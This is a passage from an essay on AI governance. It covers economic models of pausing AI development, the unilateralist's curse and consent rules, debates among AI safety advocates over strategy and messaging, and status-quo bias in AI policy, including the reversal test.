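The model also assumes that the measure works every time. If it works only half the time, now or later, the threshold at a 20% chance of danger rises from 44% to 100%, so the group gains nothing by hurrying. But many measures work better early. A limit on computing power, for example, is probably easier to enforce before companies have built large stocks of chips. If the measure is certain to work now but would work only half the time later, the expected loss is 10 from acting now and at least 12 from waiting, even if delay carries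 no other hazard. The group then knows more after waiting but can do less about it, as in Collingridge's dilemma.

### Economic models of pausing and slowing AI

Economists have recently built more detailed models of the same choice. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) studies when a pause in AI development reduces the chance of catastrophe, defined as an irreversible loss of human control. A developer divides its computing power among serving customers, making AI more capable and doing safety research. The danger comes partly from running the current AI model, which continues during a pause, and partly from building a stronger one, which stops. Safety research builds up knowledge that reduces all later danger.

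In the simplest version, the developer resumes the same path after its pause. The value of an extra month is then

mA − w

A is the total danger still ahead, m is the share of A that a month of safety research removes, and w is the danger of running the current model for that month. If safety research achieves nothing, m is zero, and in this version a pause only adds danger.

Gan takes his main numbers from Lifland's group, the AI Futures Project. At full speed, going from AI that can automate software engineering to AI that outperforms top experts at almost everything takes 18 months and carries a 75% chance of catastrophe. At the start, the current model is nearly harmless and almost all the danger lies ahead, so a month of research prevents far more risk than it adds. By about month 16, a month of research adds more risk than it prevents, because the current model is already dangerous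 and little danger remains that new knowledge could reduce.

In Gan's model, a 12-month pause at the start cuts the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 15% if the developer moves its computing power from capability research to safety research. This is weak evidence that pauses work, because Gan set the productivity of safety research so that a year's pause would help, based on the AI Futures Project's judgement that strict regulation would cut that chance to about 40%. The model is more useful for showing how the best timing changes with the assumptions.

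Suppose that, as AI improves, safety research becomes three times as productive, and that half of what researchers learn early on no longer applies by the end. The best time to start the pause then moves to about month 9, but waiting until then lowers the chance of catastrophe only slightly, from 30% for a pause at the start to 27%.

A limit on monthly danger narrows the choice further. At one such limit, under the same assumptions, a government would have about ten weeks, between months 13.5 and 15.8, to start an acceptable pause. An earlier pause wouldn't produce enough useful knowledge to protect the most powerful models, and a later one would begin after the developer had already broken the limit.

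Gan also asks whether a government can promise both a cap on monthly danger and a delay of no more than 12 months, so that a rival can't catch up. At his main cap, no policy can keep both promises unless the government can rule out safety research being less than 57% as productive as he assumed. He finds a policy that keeps both if productivity is at least 69% of what he assumed. Under this policy, the developer spends the first year entirely on safety research and then follows its original path a year late. Because computing power keeps growing, it can do this with a smaller share of its machines and use the rest for safety. At that 69% minimum, the policy leaves an 8% chance of catastrophe, and customers lose 13% of the value they would have received over five years.

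These results depend on the generous assumptions that developers obey the rules, the rival matters only as a fixed deadline, and the danger ends when the 18-month journey does. Nobody has measured the productivity of safety research in these terms. Gan's result is a reason to try to measure it before choosing a pause, although measuring also takes time.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom is more willing to hurry. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition. It considers the interests of people alive today, many of whom might live longer and better lives with superintelligence's help. Deaths during a delay are irreversible for them too. In a passage quoted by the newsletter Import AI (2026), Bostrom favours launching as soon as possible when the initial risk is low, unless safety research is progressing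 exceptionally fast, in which case a delay of a couple of months may be worthwhile. For many other settings, he recommends moving quickly until the technology is available and then pausing briefly. His approach leaves out the future generations that extinction would prevent, and counting them would strengthen the case for a longer delay.

Koh and Sanguanmoo study how a government should regulate a company that gains more from a technology's success, or suffers less from its failure, than society does. The technology is either good or bad, and at first nobody knows which. The company can expand it but can never scale it back. The company may know more than the government, which doesn't know exactly how the company learns.

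They find that the best policy for the worst case is an adaptive speed limit. The government caps how far the company can expand the technology in each period and changes the cap as it learns more. The company may go more slowly, which keeps open the chance to stop if bad news arrives and also benefits society. Of the policies with the same worst-case guarantee, this is the only one that, under their assumptions, the government would never have a clear reason to abandon partway through.

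A speed limit suits irreversible expansion better than either full speed or a permanent ban. But Koh and Sanguanmoo don't say where the limit should be or how to enforce it, and they model a single company with no foreign rivals. They also suggest that the 2023 open letter calling for a pause in large AI experiments was premature, since more powerful systems had not caused significant harm and had taught people a great deal. This is fair evidence that scaling up brought useful knowledge, but weaker evidence that it was safe, because even if it had carried a small risk of irreversible disaster, the disaster probably would not have happened.

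### What people can and cannot undo in AI

Once a developer publishes a model's weights, the numbers that store what it has learned, anyone can copy them, and the developer can't recall the copies. It can withdraw the licence or stop offering updates, but people who ignore the licence can keep using the model. A developer that waits can still publish the weights later, so the case for caution is strong here, although the harm from a release may fade as defences improve or the model becomes obsolete.

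Postponing construction of a data centre leaves more options open than building it first and pausing later, as long as rivals don't build instead. An owner can switch off a finished data centre in a day or use it for other work, but can't easily recover the cost of building it, so the owner and its lenders have a strong reason to keep it in use. The machines also remain available for a rapid restart during a pause. Gan reports the AI Futures Project's warning that computing power left idle under an international agreement could lead to very fast progress once the agreement ended.

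A legislature can amend or repeal a law, and it can include an expiry date. But companies and regulators organise themselves around the rules, so repeal may take years and leave costs behind. Each year without a law also allows companies to sign contracts and attract investors on the assumption that none is coming, which gives those companies and investors reasons to oppose one.

States can usually leave a treaty after giving notice, but they can't take back what inspectors have learned, and they may need years to replace equipment they have destroyed. Some difficulty in leaving is useful in a treaty to restrain AI, because a promise that either side can drop overnight gives little reassurance in an assurance game, where each side will cooperate only if it expects the other to. A government that insists on keeping its own exit easy may therefore lose the chance of an agreement.

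Reversing a decision doesn't automatically restore lost trust, which can take much longer to rebuild than to lose. Safety advocates can lose trust by raising a false alarm, imposing a measure on people who had no say in it, or staying quiet about a danger they believed was serious. A researcher who waits for certainty before giving a warning may later have to explain why they didn't speak up sooner.

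## When does requiring consent protect, and when does it hand out a veto?

Requiring a researcher to get colleagues' consent before publishing a dangerous discovery can prevent accidental harm to everyone, because the colleagues may all think publishing would be a mistake. If a government needs every AI company's consent to pass a law, the same requirement may let a single company block the law indefinitely.

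### The unilateralist's curse

*The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) gives a good argument for seeking consent. In its example, twenty countries can each cool the planet by spraying sulphate particles into the air. Nineteen decide against it, but one estimates that the benefits outweigh the costs and sprays, which lowers the temperature for everyone. Each country honestly estimates what spraying would be worth to the world, not just to itself. Some estimates are too high and some too low, and the country with the highest estimate decides for all twenty.

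As a group grows, the average of its members' honest estimates tends to get closer to the truth, but the highest estimate gets further from it, because a bigger group is more likely to include someone who badly overestimates. Economists call the same problem in auctions the winner's curse, since the winner is often the bidder who most overvalued the prize.

In the mathematical version, each of N parties estimates the value of an action and acts if the estimate is above zero. If the action is in fact harmful, and each party has a chance p of thinking otherwise, the chance that somebody takes it is

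1 − (1 − p)ᴺ

Suppose the action's true value is −1 and the parties' errors in estimating it have a standard deviation of 1. A single party would act wrongly 16% of the time, but with four parties, at least one would act wrongly about half the time.

In 1859 Australia had almost no wild rabbits, though many people could have introduced them. Thomas Austin imported a dozen or two, reportedly remarking that a few rabbits "could do little harm". Their descendants destroyed large areas of farmland. The curse is worst for irreversible steps like this. It also affects reversible actions, because people waste effort undoing one another's mistakes and may not notice the harm in time.

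### The same curse in reverse

When a plan needs everyone's agreement, the party with the lowest estimate of its value decides whether it goes ahead. For example, any of the five permanent members of the United Nations Security Council can block a resolution that every other member supports. Bostrom and colleagues treat this as the reverse form of the unilateralist's curse. In the usual form, the party with the highest estimate goes ahead alone.

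Suppose 11 parties judge whether a proposed action is good, and each is independently wrong 10% of the time. The chance of a mistake depends on how many of them must agree:

| Parties that must agree | Chance of taking a bad action | Chance of blocking a good action |
|---|---|---|
| Any one | 69% | Almost none |
| Three | 9% | Almost none |
| Six (a majority) | 0.03% | 0.03% |
| Nine | Almost none | 9% |
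| All eleven | Almost none | 69% |

Majority rule does well because it goes wrong only if six parties make the same mistake at once. Requiring everyone's agreement causes as many mistakes as letting anyone act alone, but the mistakes are failures to act.

A stricter rule than a majority makes sense if bad actions do much more harm than missed opportunities. If eleven people vote and good and bad proposals are equally common, requiring seven votes instead of six is worthwhile once a bad action does more than 9 times as much harm as blocking a good one. The harm must be more than 729 times as great to justify requiring eight votes instead of seven, and about 387 million times as great to justify requiring all eleven instead of ten. A measure meant to prevent a catastrophe is unlikely to meet that last threshold, because blocking it may also lead to a catastrophe.

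Without binding rules, AI development fits both the top and bottom rows of the table. Any one developer can release a dangerous system, and if each developer will pause only while all the others do, any one developer can end the pause.

The table's figures hold only if the parties' mistakes are independent, but developers who rely on the same safety tests will miss the same faults. Suppose half of each party's errors come from a shared mistake that misleads all 11 parties 5% of the time. A majority then approves a bad action about 5% of the time, roughly 170 times as often as when mistakes are independent. Requiring unanimity is no better, because a shared mistake leads every party to approve. When any party can act alone, shared mistakes reduce the risk of a bad action from 69% to 48%, because the parties' errors overlap.

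The figures also assume that all the parties want the same thing. If one of the 11 would profit from the action and always supports it, a majority approves a bad action 0.16% of the time. If five always support it, a majority approves a bad action 47% of the time. A single party that benefits from refusing can do more damage under a unanimity rule, because it blocks every good action. This is a strong reason not to make safety rules depend on the agreement of every company they would restrain.

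### Ways to lift the curse

Bostrom and colleagues propose a "principle of conformity" for people who act for the common good and could each take or block an action alone. Each person should become less likely to act or block alone, by enough that the group no longer does either too often. The paper describes three ways to achieve this.

The simplest approach is to share evidence and reasoning before anyone decides. This may not be possible if the parties don't know who the others are, or if sharing the information is itself the dangerous act. People may also still disagree after a full discussion.

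Another approach is for each party to correct its own judgement by asking, before it acts alone, what the action would be worth if everyone else had considered it and decided against it. In the paper's example, a party that knows it is the only one able to act should go ahead if it estimates the action's value to be above zero. The estimate should be at least 0.54 if two parties could act, and at least 1 if four could.

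This correction also applies to vetoes. Someone about to block a plan should assume that everyone else wants to go ahead. In AI safety, a person who urges a colleague not to give a public warning because it might backfire should doubt that judgement as much as the colleague should doubt the urge to speak.

The last way is for each party to act as the group decides, even if it still disagrees. The parties could follow existing laws and customs, hold a majority vote, or act only if they believe a majority would vote in favour. Even letting the tallest person decide would remove the bias towards action, though it would leave the group exposed to that person's errors. Laws work less well across borders, because the same curse applies to countries. If each country decides for itself, the one with the most favourable view of a technology is the most likely to allow it.

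Acting without a company's consent is different from acting unilaterally. A legislature that votes to restrict AI companies against their wishes has made a collective decision, much like the votes that Bostrom and colleagues recommend. A company acts unilaterally when it releases a risky model on its own judgement, so the principle of conformity applies at least as strongly to developers as to their critics.

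Bostrom and colleagues also consider the awkward case of Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers, secret documents that revealed how hopeless the American military position in Vietnam was. Most of the people with access to them presumably opposed a leak, so if Ellsberg had imagined a vote among them and followed the result, he would have kept quiet. Bostrom and colleagues reply that the vote could include outsiders, and that people may remember successful mavericks better than failed ones. But they accept that if a group's members are already too reluctant to act alone, more conformity will make things worse. Critics of passivity think this has happened in AI safety.

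### Whose consent counts?

A vote among the parties able to act has the advantage that they are often easy to identify. But two out of three such parties might vote for an action that almost all of the millions of people affected oppose. Limiting the vote to these parties can also skew it, as Bostrom and colleagues point out, because people who thought a project was a bad idea may never have built the means to carry it out. This is a serious problem for AI, because many people who think superintelligence is too dangerous to build have stayed away from the companies trying to build it. A vote among frontier developers would leave out many of the people most likely to object.

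Governments represent far more people, but the few that host frontier developers answer only to their own citizens. Akshyae Singh, who grew up in India and runs a programme for people who make videos about AI safety, objects that a field with few people like him can't know what would benefit him. "Like, how do you know how I feel?" he asks in Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* (2026).

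Opinion polls are a rough substitute for asking everyone exposed to the risk, which is impossible because they include future generations. In October 2025 Gallup found that 80% of Americans wanted rules for AI safety and data security even if AI developed more slowly as a result, according to *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*. This is good evidence that the public doesn't consent to unregulated development, but weaker evidence that it would accept any particular restriction.

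Widening the group whose consent is required leaves open which act needs that consent. If everyone affected has a veto, one person can block the building of superintelligence when development requires consent, or block a ban when the ban does. Anyone who requires consent for restraint but not for development needs to justify the difference.

### Is it a betrayal to push for caution?

Some people in AI safety have seen pressure to slow AI as "defecting" against AI researchers, which in game theory means breaking a cooperative arrangement. Many of those researchers are their friends, and Scott Alexander and others worried about losing their goodwill. Grace quotes Steven Byrnes, who works on AI safety and put this worry especially bluntly. He predicted that regulation to slow research would fail because politicians, voters and businesses like scientific progress, which creates jobs and cures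 diseases. He also expected the attempt to be "massively counterproductive", because AI researchers would come to see safety advocates as enemies, fools or Luddites.

Grace thinks "defection" is the wrong word for asking AI researchers to be cautious. They presumably don't want to destroy the world, and many agree that AI poses a serious risk, so asking for caution is cooperative with them. She also thinks they have no moral right to endanger everyone else. She finds it odd to call an arrangement cooperative if safety advocates keep quiet about what they want while the other side keeps building dangerous AI.

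She admits the matter would be harder if researchers were confident their work was safe and she disagreed. But in the survey she cites, the median researcher put the chance of AI causing human extinction at 5–10%, and about half were more pessimistic than she was. She doubts that any responsible person could be sure of their own judgement when researchers in their own field rate the risk that high.

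Grace accepts that AI researchers might react badly, but argues that people should describe this risk as "we might get punished", not "we shouldn't defect". A duty to cooperate would bind advocates even when speaking out would do a lot of good, whereas they can weigh the risk of punishment against the benefits or try to reduce it. She also worries that talk of defection makes the hostility more likely, just as someone who described every evening with friends as "cheating on my partner" would give the partner reason to feel hurt by something innocent.

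Grace adds that even if pressure from the AI safety community counted as a betrayal, the same pressure from anyone else would not. Many people outside the community have a stake in the outcome and owe AI researchers no special loyalty.

Byrnes's argument is a prediction, and later events count against parts of it. An NBC News poll reported by Transformer found that American voters had a more negative net view of AI than of ICE, the immigration enforcement agency. The 1,386 employees who signed the July 2026 statement on pacing the frontier evidently didn't regard everyone worried about speed as an enemy. But those employees chose to sign, so we can infer little from them about colleagues who didn't, and public disapproval doesn't guarantee a law.

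### Moderates and radicals

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), one of the oldest AI safety organisations, openly calls for an international ban on building more capable AI. Incrementalists ask for smaller changes, such as better tests and more honest reporting, and try to stay on good terms with companies and officials.

In *An epistemic advantage of working as a moderate* (2025), Buck Shlegeris defends part of the incrementalist approach. He works at Redwood Research, a safety organisation, where he looks for easy precautions that AI companies might adopt. He argues that this work helps him think clearly because company staff know a lot about AI and will notice if he exaggerates or makes a weak argument. He can also make a specific request and see whether they act on it. The people he calls "radicals" seek burdensome restrictions and must win over politicians and the public,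 who know less about AI and give them less attention. In his experience, this makes radicals careless with arguments and too ready to repeat slogans.

Shlegeris accepts that moderates can become too friendly to AI companies. He also thinks radical activism is promising, and says the advantages he describes are not strong reasons to believe moderates have the better strategy.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded MIRI, replied that moderates tend to believe whatever sounds moderate. He pointed to a report from Open Philanthropy, a major funder of AI safety, whose median forecast for human-level AI was 2050. Other commenters objected that moderate strategies don't require moderate beliefs, and that he had got some facts wrong about his examples, which he accepted. One added that the report had given about a 25% chance by 2040, while Yudkowsky's own statements at the time seemed to imply about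 50%. That difference is real but small for forecasts of this kind.

A better objection is that Shlegeris is like someone looking for lost keys under a streetlight because the light is good there. Finding out which cheap precaution a company will accept is easier than finding out how to change the way the world governs AI. Moderates may get clear feedback because they have chosen an easier problem. Their work can still be useful, but quick feedback doesn't show which problem matters more.

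Ryan Greenblatt, a colleague of Shlegeris, tentatively estimates the risk of an AI takeover at about 45% if companies make roughly today's efforts and about 7% under a strong, enforced international agreement with a slowdown, according to *The current bottleneck is political will, not research*. The difference suggests how much the larger problem could matter, but these are one person's judgements and don't address whether such an agreement is achievable.

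Ngo has warned that campaigning for a pause could change the campaigners for the worse. He would like AI safety to attract the researchers most curious about how AI models work. He fears the field could instead reject useful technical research for not solving the "real problem", much like the parts of environmentalism that oppose nuclear power and carbon capture. But he said public advocacy for strong rules could still be valuable.

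One reply to Ngo suggested the opposite, that technical research might achieve too little or draw more talent into building AI, while advocates might repeat environmentalism's successes in winning laws and directing vast sums into clean technology. Both outcomes are possible. Ngo's account is a reason to watch how a campaign treats inconvenient evidence, but it doesn't show that campaigns usually turn out as he describes.

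The two camps also misread each other. MIRI's Rob Bensinger published an exchange in which Shlegeris told him he seemed to have misunderstood a more moderate writer's position. The writer was worried about an AI takeover and wanted to prevent it, including by regulation. Bensinger had described those views so differently that Shlegeris at first suspected him of dishonesty or carelessness.

### Speaking plainly about extinction

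Informed consent requires people to know what the risk is, so speaking plainly about it has value even when it doesn't persuade. Honesty is central to Alfour's case. He argues that many people would consider it dishonest for an AI policy worker to believe in extinction risk without making that clear. He thinks the field keeps producing respectable alternatives to telling the public and politicians about the danger, such as think tanks that rarely mention extinction and safety jobs at AI companies. He calls this tendency "the Spectre".

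Alfour divides political work into getting attention, giving information, persuading and prompting action. He thinks persuasion is the easiest because lawmakers who know of the danger naturally care about staying alive. Nate Soares, MIRI's president, reaches a similar conclusion in *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger*, drawing on the response to his book with Yudkowsky, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. He thinks many people in AI policy are too timid. When friends were drafting SB 1047, a failed California bill that would have more or less required AI companies to file annual safety reports, he advised them to be much more explicit about extinction.

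Critics questioned how much ControlAI's 112 supporters proved. One counted only 35 of the 650 members of the House of Commons among them. He searched for public statements on AI by five of those 35 and found that one had given a speech about superintelligence. For the other four, he found either nothing or comments on matters such as deepfakes and data centres. Alfour pointed to two House of Lords debates in January 2026, on extinction risk and on a possible moratorium, but the critic replied that the Lords has little power and debates several subjects a day.

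The signatures don't show that plain speech works better than quieter methods, because lawmakers can sign with little effort or risk. The critic also noted that the one speech he found relied on experiments by Apollo Research, which tests AI models for dangerous behaviour. Alfour treats this sort of technical work as a distraction.

Britain may also be unusually receptive. *What we learned from briefing 70 lawmakers on the threat*, an account of ControlAI's work, reports that Labour promised to strengthen the AI safety institute the Conservatives had set up. By its account, Republicans in the United States often assume that whatever Biden did was bad, and Democrats assume the same of Trump. A frank message that wins support from both parties in Britain could therefore become partisan there.

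ControlAI once tried a less direct message by campaigning against deepfakes. Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, said the campaign exaggerated the harm and suspected that its real aim was to slow AI down. Alfour denied that it was misleading. Whoever is right, leading with a popular concern instead of one's main worry is risky, because people who discover the main worry later may feel tricked into agreeing.

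### A wider movement

People who want a broader movement propose starting with concerns the public already has. Transformer describes a March 2026 protest outside Anthropic's San Francisco office that drew between a few dozen and a couple of hundred people, and argues that campaigns about jobs, surveillance, children and data centres could attract far more. It cites a 2025 Seismic poll in which existential risk came last among the public's concerns about AI in every demographic group. Supporters see these concerns as connected because losing a job to a machine and losing control of machines both mean losing power to AI and its owners.

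The poll is also compatible with Alfour's view, since people may rank extinction last only because nobody has explained it to them. A ranking of worries can't show which message would change someone's mind. A better test would randomly assign people different messages, then check weeks later what they believed and whether they had acted on it.

Anton Leicht, a commentator on AI policy, opposes building a popular movement for AI safety. He thinks the safety community's best assets are its experts' credibility and the public's vague support for regulation, and that a badly run movement could lose both. He also expects that a broad campaign would drop extinction risk, because popular demands don't always make good policy. Alex McCoy of Humans First, an advocacy group, answers that Congress will legislate on AI anyway and that organised groups will shape the result. If the safety community stays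 away, he says, "its concerns will be left out".

Blunt language can also damage the people who use it. The Center for AI Safety parted ways with its director of public engagement, John Sherman, little more than two weeks after hiring him. Clips had surfaced of him calling burning down AI labs the "proper reaction" to the AI race, wording he said he regretted. In April 2026 someone threw a Molotov cocktail at the home of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. Police arrested a 20-year-old man who had written about extinction from AI and had reportedly posted in a chat group run by the campaign group PauseAI, which condemned the attack and all violence. Transformer argues that decades of alarming messages about the climate have not produced the violence one might expect, and that organised politics gives angry people a better option than violence.

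Leicht's worry about extinction risk disappearing from the agenda is more serious if every member of a coalition must approve every demand, because the members least concerned about extinction could then keep it off the list. A coalition can avoid this by agreeing on a few common demands and letting each group campaign for its own.

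## How can status-quo bias be told apart from prudence?

A politician who refuses to back an AI treaty because it might backfire may have weighed the risks carefully, or may just be used to a world without one. Status-quo bias means favoring the present state more than the reasons support, simply because it is the present state. It is hard to spot because prudent and biased people often give the same reasons.

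### How strongly people favour the default

Samuelson and Zeckhauser (1988), in *Status Quo Bias in Decision Making*, gave a questionnaire to 486 students, most of them studying for an MBA. In one question, students imagined inheriting a fortune from a great-uncle and chose whether to invest it in a moderately risky company, a high-risk company, treasury bills or municipal bonds. When no existing investment was mentioned, 32% chose municipal bonds. When much of the inheritance was already in municipal bonds, 47% chose them, and when it was already in something else, 21% did. Students were told that switching would cost almost nothing.

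The groups answering each version were small, but the same pattern appeared in most questions. If a share n of students chose an option when there was no default, roughly 0.17 + 0.83n chose it when it was the default, and roughly 0.83n chose it when another option was the default. With two equally popular options, the default would therefore get about 59% and the other about 41%. With four, the default would get about 38% and the others about 21% each. The default had less influence on students with a strong preference. AI policy offers many options, and few people have firm views about them, so the default could matter a lot.

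Defaults can also influence people who make changes. Students playing a water commissioner had to divide scarce water between a town and its farmers. Given the same facts about demand, they allotted the town an average of 153,000 acre-feet if the previous commissioner had allotted it 100,000, and 200,000 if the previous commissioner had allotted it 300,000.

Xiao, Lam and colleagues (2021), in *Revisiting status quo bias*, registered their plans in advance and repeated four of the questions with two groups of just over 300 Americans. They found strong support for the bias in three, including the one about investments, but not in the fourth, about the colour of a car. In the original results, the default clearly influenced students when they chose among four car colours, but not when they chose between tan and white.

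The students had nothing at stake, so Samuelson and Zeckhauser also looked at real choices of health insurance by Harvard University's employees. Only about 3% switched plans each year. As the two economists point out, this isn't evidence of bias in itself, because people may simply like what they have. They therefore compared long-standing members with new ones, who had no existing plan to stick with. The figures show how many in each age group chose the oldest dominant plan, Blue Cross/Blue Shield:

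| Age | Enrolled in 1985–86 | Enrolled before 1980 |
|---|---|---|
| **21–31** | 6% | 27% |
| **32–41** | 12% | 33% |
| **42–51** | 23% | 43% |
| **52–61** | 25% | 50% |

Some long-standing members probably had a good reason to stay, since the plan let them keep their own doctor. When Harvard introduced a cheaper version that also allowed this, 466 members moved to it within a year. The comparison is good evidence that people stay with old choices they wouldn't make afresh, but it can't show how much of this is a mistake.

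Steven Levitt (2021) studied people who let a coin toss guide a major decision they were struggling with, such as whether to leave a job or end a relationship. Six months later, those who made a change tended to report being happier than those who didn't, including when the coin prompted the change. This suggests that people who are torn about a change are often too cautious. But the participants were volunteers who were already undecided, so the result is weak evidence about people with strong reasons to stay as they are.

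### Harm from acting and harm from not acting

Omission bias is the tendency to judge harm caused by acting as worse than equal or greater harm caused by not acting. Suppose a disease will kill 10 in every 10,000 children, and a vaccine will prevent it but kill 5. A parent who refuses the vaccine for fear of causing a death accepts twice the risk. Ilana Ritov and Jonathan Baron (1990) asked people about hypothetical vaccines and found that many were reluctant to accept one even when it was less dangerous than the disease.

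Omission bias and status-quo bias often point the same way, because people can usually keep things as they are by doing nothing. But a preference for not acting isn't always a mistake. In *Status Quo Bias, Rationality, and Conservatism about Value*, Nebel (2015) imagines two strangers drowning. You could save them by taking a lifebuoy from your mother, who would then drown. Most people would refuse, and few would call their refusal a bias.

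A drastic measure that put unwilling people in mortal danger would be a little like taking the lifebuoy, but a law that delayed the sale of a new AI model would be much less like it. Someone who appeals to the difference between acting and not acting therefore needs to say whom the measure would wrong, and how.

### The opposite error

Michael Bar-Eli and colleagues (2007) studied goalkeepers facing penalty kicks in professional football. The goalkeepers nearly always dived to one side, although they would have had a better chance of stopping the ball by staying in the centre. The researchers called this "action bias" and attributed it to the expectation that goalkeepers will dive, which makes letting in a goal feel worse if they stood still. The advantage of staying in the centre would presumably shrink if goalkeepers did it regularly, because kickers would aim away from the centre more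 often.

People working on AI safety could also act too soon. After a serious AI incident, an official may look negligent for waiting for an investigation and responsible for announcing a hasty rule. Ngo warned that fear can have a similar effect.

The goalkeepers also show that the normal choice can be to act, since they routinely dive. In an AI company that releases a new model every few months, releasing the next one is routine, and an employee who wants to hold it back has to argue for a change.

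### The reversal test

Pointing out that biases exist doesn't settle who has one. Someone who accuses opponents of fearing change can expect them to reply that he is in love with novelty. Bostrom and Ord (2006), in *The Reversal Test*, proposed a way to make progress, which works as follows:

1. Someone believes that increasing a certain quantity would make things worse overall.
2. Ask whether decreasing it would also make things worse.
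3. If they say yes, ask why the present amount should be better than slightly more or slightly less.
4. If they have no good answer, suspect status-quo bias.

The reasoning is that most quantities could take many values, and few of these are better than the values just above and below them. It would be a coincidence if the present value were one of those few.

Bostrom and Ord's main example is a safe, affordable treatment that would make people more intelligent. Many people who think the treatment would have bad results also think it would be bad to make everyone less intelligent, so they need to explain why the present level is best. The US President's Council on Bioethics worried about much longer lives and said it wouldn't want shorter ones either, but it didn't explain why the present lifespan should be best. The philosopher Michael Sandel may pass the test. He opposes genetic enhancement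 because it gives parents too much control over their children, and he seems to think that parents already have too much.

### The double reversal test

Opponents of a change can answer the simple test by saying that any change would be too disruptive. Bostrom and Ord designed a longer version to address this objection. In it, a poison that nobody can remove gets into the water supply and will cause mild brain damage. Doctors can offer a treatment that permanently raises intelligence by just enough to offset the damage, and most people would want it.

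Years later the poison is about to disappear. If people do nothing, they will become more intelligent than they were before the poisoning, because the treatment still works. Almost nobody would say they should damage their brains to stay as they are. But if it is good to end up more intelligent in this way, it is hard to see why using the treatment today, when there is no poison, would be bad.

The test works because the status quo has two meanings in the story. Keeping it means preserving people's intelligence when the poison arrives, but not interfering once the poison disappears. A person attached only to the present will tend to switch from the first meaning to the second and end up accepting a change they had opposed.

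### Good reasons to leave things alone

Bostrom and Ord accept that people can often answer the simple test, for example by arguing that evolution has already found a good balance. The size of the human heart relative to the body is probably about right, because evolution would have weeded out hearts much too large or too small. But evolution doesn't always suit people to modern life. A taste for sugar helped when food was scarce and now contributes to obesity.

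This answer seems weak for AI. Competition between companies favours speeds of development that attract customers and investors. Those speeds needn't be safe, just as evolution doesn't necessarily favour traits that make people happy.

Transition costs are often a better reason to keep the status quo. The metric system may be superior to American measurements, but changing every road sign and machine in the United States could cost more than it is worth. One of Nebel's thought experiments helps check whether transition costs are someone's real reason. He imagines a genie who could switch British traffic to the right-hand side of the road overnight, without accidents or confusion. Someone who opposes a licensing law for AI because of the disruption could imagine a genie introducing it just as smoothly. If they would still object, disruption isn't their main reason.

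Risk is also a good reason to oppose a change if the possible losses are larger than the possible gains. Bostrom and Ord warn that uncertainty alone isn't enough, because a change can turn out better than expected as well as worse. They add that people may find the dangers of a change easier to imagine than its benefits.

Someone may also believe we owe more to existing people than to different people we might create. Bostrom and Ord consider this as a possible reason not to select more intelligent children. This belief is less relevant to whether to slow AI, because many of the effects would fall on people alive today.

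Promises give a different kind of reason to preserve the status quo. A government that has promised companies stable rules for five years has some reason to keep those rules, even if different ones would now be slightly better. The reversal tests can't properly account for this reason because they deal only with whether the consequences are good.

### How far the test reaches

Clarke (2016), in *The reversal test, status quo bias, and opposition to human cognitive enhancement*, argues that the test is useful in fewer situations than Bostrom and Ord recognise, and that they overlook one way of answering it. Bostrom and Ord's own conditions require a quantity that can go up or down, such as the pace of AI development. The test is therefore harder to use on a yes-or-no decision like whether to publish a model's weights.

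Nebel's deeper objection is that preferring something because it is the status quo can be rational. He draws on the philosopher G. A. Cohen's view that people have reason to preserve valuable things that exist, even if they could replace them with something equally good or better. In the Bible, God lets Satan kill Job's children and later gives him ten more, but Job still has reason to regret losing the first ones. Cohen's view extends this attitude to works of art, cultures and institutions. On this view, a person can oppose both an increase and a decrease in human intelligence because either would damage a way of life they value. Nebel accepts that other reasons may outweigh this one.

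This sort of conservatism doesn't support passivity about AI. If superintelligence threatens people and institutions that exist today, someone who wants to preserve them has a reason to support strong measures. Nebel notes that sometimes only a change to the status quo can save something valuable.

In *Wisdom of the Established Pattern*, Janhonen defends the bias more broadly, suggesting that such instincts probably have some lasting adaptive value. This may be true for familiar dangers, but people have no long experience with machines more capable than they are.

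### Which status quo does AI have?

Nebel observes that different outcomes can count as the status quo, depending on what one compares. When Coca-Cola changed its recipe in 1985, its drinkers could stay loyal to the brand or to the taste, but not to both. AI policy has the same ambiguity. Neither Nebel nor Bostrom and Ord discuss it, but their ideas extend to it fairly easily:

| What stays the same | What this requires | What the reversal test asks |
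|---|---|---|
| **Today's AI capabilities** | A halt to training stronger models | Would weaker AI also be worse? |
| **Today's pace of development** | Some limit on further acceleration | Would a faster pace also be worse? |
| **Today's rules** | No new laws | Would weaker rules also be worse? |

The rules, the models and the pace of progress can't all stay the same. If the rules don't change, companies will keep building stronger models. The pace may change too, since METR estimates that it has been rising at Anthropic. A legislator who votes against every AI bill out of caution keeps today's laws but accepts rapid changes in almost everything they apply to.

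Someone might oppose halving the pace of AI development because a rival country could take the lead. One way to check for status-quo bias is to ask whether they would support doubling the pace. If they would, they aren't attached to the present pace, although they still need to show that a bigger lead is worth the extra danger. If they think doubling it would be reckless, they should explain why investors, chip factories and competing companies happen to have produced roughly the right speed.

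People who want to keep the present pace may have a good explanation. If their country leads by three months, slowing down much could lose the lead, while speeding up would leave less time for safety tests. But this justifies staying near the present pace only if the rival would continue at full speed. The test doesn't count against Amodei, who opposes a halt but wants a slower pace than today's, though his view may still be wrong for other reasons.

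People who want to halt AI development can be asked whether the world would be better off with the weaker models of 2022. It is consistent for them to say yes, but if they say no, they have to explain why today's models are powerful enough without being too powerful.

One explanation is that people already depend on today's models and can't recall the ones whose weights are public, so going back would be disruptive or impossible. Another is that superintelligence would be an enormous change. Bostrom and Ord accept that their test is less decisive for large changes, because a wide range of values is more likely to contain a best point in the middle. A person could reasonably think that both a world with no AI and a world with superintelligence would be worse than the present one.

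These are good reasons to stop somewhere before superintelligence, but they don't show that today's level is the right place. A slightly stronger model is a small change, so supporters of an immediate halt need a further reason to reject it. They could argue that nobody knows which small step will be the dangerous one. They should also be wary if their preferred limit rises with each new release. Someone who thought in 2023 that models had reached the safe limit should think today's are too powerful, unless they have since learned something reassuring.

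The double reversal test needs a temporary outside event. In one example, a glut of cheap chips is about to double the pace of AI development, and governments respond with a speed limit that keeps the pace where it was. Three years later the glut ends. If the limit stays, development will be slower than it was at the start. Someone who would keep the limit at that point has some reason to support one today, even without a glut.

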